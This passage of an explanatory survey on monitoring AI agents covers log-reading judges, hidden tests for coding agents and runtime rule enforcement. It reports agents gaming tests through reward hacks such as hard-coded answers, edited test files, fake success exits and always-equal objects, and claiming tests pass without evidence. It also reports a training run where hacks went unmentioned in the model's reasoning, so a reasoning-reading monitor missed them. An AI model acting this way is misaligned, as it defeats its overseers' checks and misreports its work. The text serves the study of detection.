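The model that read only the request and the reply flagged most of the serious faults, but often because the type of request made it suspicious. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply exactly as it was in the correct run. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Recall alone would not show this, so Mohammadi recommends pairing every faulty run with its correct original and reporting the difference between the two alarm rates.

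When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults of those four kinds and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. It did badly only on the invented promises, catching 9 of 50. It flagged one of the four different promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs combined.

The result is encouraging for monitors that read logs, but the support desk is an easy case. The judge had the written procedure, and the log contained every fact needed to apply it. In the deleted-customer case, the log lacks the deciding fact, an email address that no tool call fetched. The sample is also small, since zero false alarms in 100 correct runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, that rate would make almost half of the alarms false.

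Real records often contain less than the full log. A system may merge several tool calls into one step, hand part of the job to another agent that returns only a result, or shorten the history to save space. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had seven models judge 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, including 754 AgentDojo runs, using the full record and reduced versions of it. Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31.0% were no longer correct when steps were merged, 30.9% when part of the work was delegated, and 20.3% when the history was shortened. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost correct verdicts.

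A lost verdict can be either a wrong answer or no answer. In these results for merged steps, the share of each depended on the judge's instructions.

| What the judge had to do | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Correct verdicts that became "no verdict" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record and decide | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cite evidence and say whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cite evidence, then audit its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

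The judges that had to cite evidence lost more verdicts in total but gave fewer wrong ones. This is often safer, because a company can respond to "no verdict" by fetching the missing data or asking a person, while nobody follows up a wrong "safe". In the extreme case, Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentDojo with merged steps, the judge lost 6% of its correct verdicts when it could decide without citing evidence and 95% when it had to cite it.

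Some of these losses occur because the models do not always give the same answer twice, not because information is missing. In a smaller test with two of the models, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked again with the same shortened record, and 23–33% of the lost verdicts came back. Restoring only the names of the actions recovered 34–54%, and restoring the full record recovered 74–83%. Some of the original verdicts may also have been correct by chance. On ATBench, the safety benchmark among the four, the judges' balanced accuracy with the full record was only about 51–66%, where guessing would score 50%.

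A judge with read access to the environment can look up what the log omits. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks. They replayed the 333 runs that involved files, databases or office software, so that a judge could open the resulting files, query the database or operate the software. The other 183 runs were web searches, where the judge could check the agent's answers with search tools. Judges with this access had an average F1 of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than that of judges that only read the log.

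The remaining errors show that access alone is not enough, because the judge still has to decide what to query. For many of the tasks, a short script written in advance could have checked the answer. Shi and colleagues also restored only the final state of each environment they replayed. In a replay of the customer example, record 318 would already be gone, and the judge would have to think to look for leftover orders.

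State checks can also supply labels for training judges that will later work without the checks, much as simulator labels helped set thresholds for robot monitors. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* uses the results of such checks to derive written criteria that predict the verdict from the record alone, for use when rerunning the check would be too expensive or unsafe. A judge can use the criteria to recognize suspect patterns, such as a deletion based only on a name, but not to determine whether a particular deletion was wrong.

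### Hidden tests as the reference for code

Coding agents usually receive some tests that their program must pass. An agent can pass them without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, correspond to the simulator's true state, but they are a weaker reference, as four invented submissions show.

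| Submission | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general solution | pass | pass | no |
| The visible tests' answers, written into the program | pass | fail | yes |
| A general solution with a bug for empty input | pass | fail | no |
| A general solution, with one difficult answer copied from a visible test | pass | pass | yes |

*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns about the case in the third row and does not treat a failed hidden test as proof of cheating. A monitor reads the solution and both the visible and hidden tests, then decides whether the model cheated. The study reports confirmed cheating as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, since a program that fails them has gained nothing. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this share reached 41% on a standard set of programming problems after reinforcement learning.

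*EvilGenie* (2025) describes the problem in the fourth row. Agents often mix a general algorithm with a cheat, so their programs pass many of the hidden tests. The benchmark therefore treats a program as suspicious if it fails even one hidden test. It also checks for edits to the test files and uses language models to judge the code, and a person reviews the flagged cases. The language-model judges were so much more effective than the hidden tests that the team dropped the tests for some of the agents. The team thus trusted the models' judgment more than the hidden tests, whereas for robots the hidden state was the reference and the model's reading of the evidence was in doubt.

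*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a stricter definition, based on three known tricks. The program can end the test run early with a signal that means success, return an object that claims to equal anything, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. A submission s counts as a confirmed hack if

D(s) ≠ ∅, and s passes the ordinary evaluator, and s fails the strict evaluator

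where D(s) is the set of tricks that a program finds in the code. Finding a trick is not enough, since the code may never run or the solution may be correct without it. Failing the strict evaluator is not enough either, because that can happen for unrelated reasons. Requiring both makes false alarms unlikely, but the definition misses any trick that is not on the list.

Whether an agent counts as cheating can also depend on the record of its actions. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), one detector is a GPT-4o judge that reads the problem and the final code but not the tool calls. It can recognize suspicious constants in the code but has no direct evidence of whether the agent opened the file with the answers. The study counts forbidden acts whatever their result, so an agent that edits the tests has cheated even if it also submits a correct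 program that would pass a hidden test.

The detectors in *FrogNano* (2026), a project to train a small coding agent, make similar distinctions. Obtaining the hidden tests, for example from a later version of the code, counts as a hack even if the agent never uses them. The detectors need only the log to identify unverified claims, where the agent's final message states that the tests pass but the log contains no passing run. The project reports these claims but does not count them as hacks, since they may still be true.

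### Written reasoning that mentioned shortcuts less often

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may reveal why an agent did something if the monitor can read it. But training can change what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model.

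During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining.

The highest possible recall for a monitor that detects only hacks discussed in the reasoning therefore fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in hacking terms would then greatly overstate even the fall in openly discussed hacks.

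In a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although it is a single comparison between two runs. Unlike a dirty camera, which loses information regardless of what the robot does, the penalty mainly removed information about the behaviour a monitor would look for, because the model scored better when its reasoning did not mention that behaviour. A threshold calibrated on records from early in the penalized run would have been wrong by the end, and only checking the solutions themselves could have revealed the error.

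### Rules enforced while the agent runs

A state check after the run cannot stop a bad deletion. Runtime enforcement checks each action before the agent carries it out, as a robot's safety filter does. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for writing runtime rules, each with a trigger, a predicate and a response. For example, a rule might be triggered by a payment, check whether the amount exceeds a limit, and if so, ask the user to confirm.

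*AutoSpec* (2026) learns rules from examples instead of relying on people to write them all. It starts with a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each area of use, records which of them hold at each event in a run, and searches for combinations that separate safe runs from unsafe ones. People can read and correct the resulting rules, but the rules can only combine predicates that someone has defined over the events in the log.

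Some predicates need nothing more than the log, while others depend on facts stored elsewhere or nowhere. The table gives examples.

| Predicate | Is it in the log? | What else a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is above 500 euros | Yes, in the tool call | Nothing, unless the agent splits the payment between sessions |
| The agent read the record before deleting it | Yes | Nothing |
| The deleted record has a surviving duplicate | Only if the agent fetched both | A database query before the deletion |
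| The recipient is allowed to see the file | Rarely | Access lists and current group memberships |
| The bank has carried out the refund | Only the bank's acknowledgement | The bank's own records |
| Someone can undo the action | No | Backup and retention settings |
| The user wanted this result | Partly, in the request | An answer from the user |

A rule about hidden facts can sometimes be replaced by a rule about procedure. The monitor cannot determine from the log whether record 318 was unique, but it can check whether the agent fetched 318's email address before deleting it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests agents this way, with fixed programs that read only the log. The agent's evidence must concern the right item in its current state, so reading record 101 would not justify deleting 318. The paper also mentions AgentAbstain, a benchmark of whether agents refrain from irreversible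 actions when they should.

A procedural rule makes the violation less likely but still possible. The agent could fetch both addresses and still draw the wrong conclusion, or another user could edit the record between the check and the deletion.

Such rules can also cause many false alarms. Mohammadi's eight rules missed every run in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy. He then tried a rule that required the full sequence of steps, which caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But on a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. An agent may have good reasons to do the steps in a different sequence, and tests with a script that always follows the same sequence can't show how often this happens.

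### What a query can and cannot settle

With the right access, a software monitor has a large advantage over a robot's monitor. A database query returns the stored email address exactly, without sensor noise or glare, and when the monitor can't see something, the cause is usually missing permissions. A software monitor can also test an action before it takes effect, which isn't possible with a physical action such as knocking over a glass. It can run a deletion on a copy of the database, or inside a transaction that it can cancel, and inspect the result before anything changes for the customer.

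These advantages apply only within the company's own systems. In a sandbox, the designers also simulate the bank, the recipient's mailbox and the supplier's website, so a state check can read them all. A deployed agent sends a request to a real bank and gets back a confirmation number. If the bank later rejects the payment, the agent's record may never show it.

Permissions can also be set incorrectly. If an agent opens a salary list, the log shows that the file system allowed the access, but not whether the company meant to allow it. A wrong setting gives the agent and the monitor the same false information, as the mislabelled road edge did for the Cruise taxi.

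Sandboxes also hide which mistakes people can repair. The designers reset the environment after each test, so a wrong deletion and a wrongly sent email each count as one violation. In a company with nightly backups, someone can restore a deleted customer record the next morning, but nobody can take back an email that its recipient has read.

The user's intent may not be stored anywhere. Suppose records 101 and 207 belonged to a mother and daughter who have the same name and share an email address. Every field the company holds would match, and the deletion would pass a state check if the check's designer had assumed, as the agent did, that the records were duplicates. Only a person can say whether the company wants one record or two for them, so the agent would have to ask before deleting anything.
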